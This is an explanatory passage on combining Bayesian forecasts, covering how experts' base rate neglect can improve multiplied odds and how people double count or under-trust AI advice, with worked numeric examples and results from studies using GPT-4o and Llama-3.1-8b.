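Experts make mistakes too, and one of them, ignoring the prior, can help a listener. In one version of their experiment, Enke and Zimmermann told participants that the unknown number came from a distribution centered on zero, with the same spread as each computer's error. The best estimate is then four fifths of the average of the computers' four estimates. In a task where that average was −1,168, the best estimate was about −934, but the median answer from people with separate sources was the average itself, which ignores the prior completely.

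*The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* finds that experts who give the base rate too little weight can make simple ways of combining their forecasts work better. A listener who multiplies two Bayesian experts' odds without knowing their shared prior can't correct for counting it twice. If each expert uses only the square root of the prior odds, the product includes the prior exactly once:

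$$\left(\sqrt{\tfrac23}\times 2\right)\times\left(\sqrt{\tfrac23}\times 2\right)=\frac23\times 2\times 2=\frac83$$

Here A and B each announce 0.620 instead of 0.571 after a favorable finding. When both findings are favorable, multiplying their odds gives the correct probability, 0.727. An investor who averages the announcements now makes the right choice every time, because the average is 0.620 after two favorable findings, just above the 0.6 threshold, and below 0.6 after any other pair.

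The benefit of neglecting the base rate depends on how much the experts neglect it and how many experts there are. If A and B ignored the prior entirely, each would announce 0.667, and multiplying their odds would give 0.8, which is too high. With three experts, each should use the cube root of the prior odds. An investor who hears only A is worse off if A neglects the base rate, because she would take his 0.620 at face value and invest when the true probability is 0.571. An investor who knows the prior gains nothing from the neglect, since she can correct Bayesian announcements herself.

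### Advice from machines

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to people who use AI advice. It assumes that a person and an AI system each see some of a common pool of clues, and it calls the share of the AI's clues that the person already has the *overlap*. For the reason Good gave, a Bayesian who knows the overlap can never expect to do worse with the AI's advice, but someone who treats the advice as independent can. Suppose a doctor has ten equally informative clues and the AI has five, four of which she also has. If she uses its advice properly, she will be as accurate as someone with 11 clues. If she counts the four shared clues twice, she will be only as accurate as someone with 9.8, which is worse than she would do without the AI. An AI with ten clues, eight of them shared, would raise her to 11.1 even with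 the double counting. Amin and colleagues find that when overlap is intermediate, weak systems typically do harm and stronger ones help. When overlap is low, advice always helps, and when it is high, either the person or the AI does better alone than the two do together.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, adds the possibility that people trust the AI too little. Distrust can offset double counting. If the doctor with ten clues gives the five-clue AI half weight, she is as accurate as someone with 10.2 clues, so the advice now helps her slightly. Kong and colleagues then estimate how people behave, using data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points,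 although they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that Bayes' rule requires. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the people it assisted. Trusting the AI the right amount would have raised their accuracy by about a further 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

That low weight resembles the way Andreoni and Mylovanov's students treated each other's bets. Kong and colleagues could estimate only roughly how far people allowed for overlap, because these tasks had little of it, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the laboratory evidence on correlation neglect. Which mistake does the most harm also changes as AI systems become more capable. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use its advice better, the AI alone will eventually outperform the person it advises.
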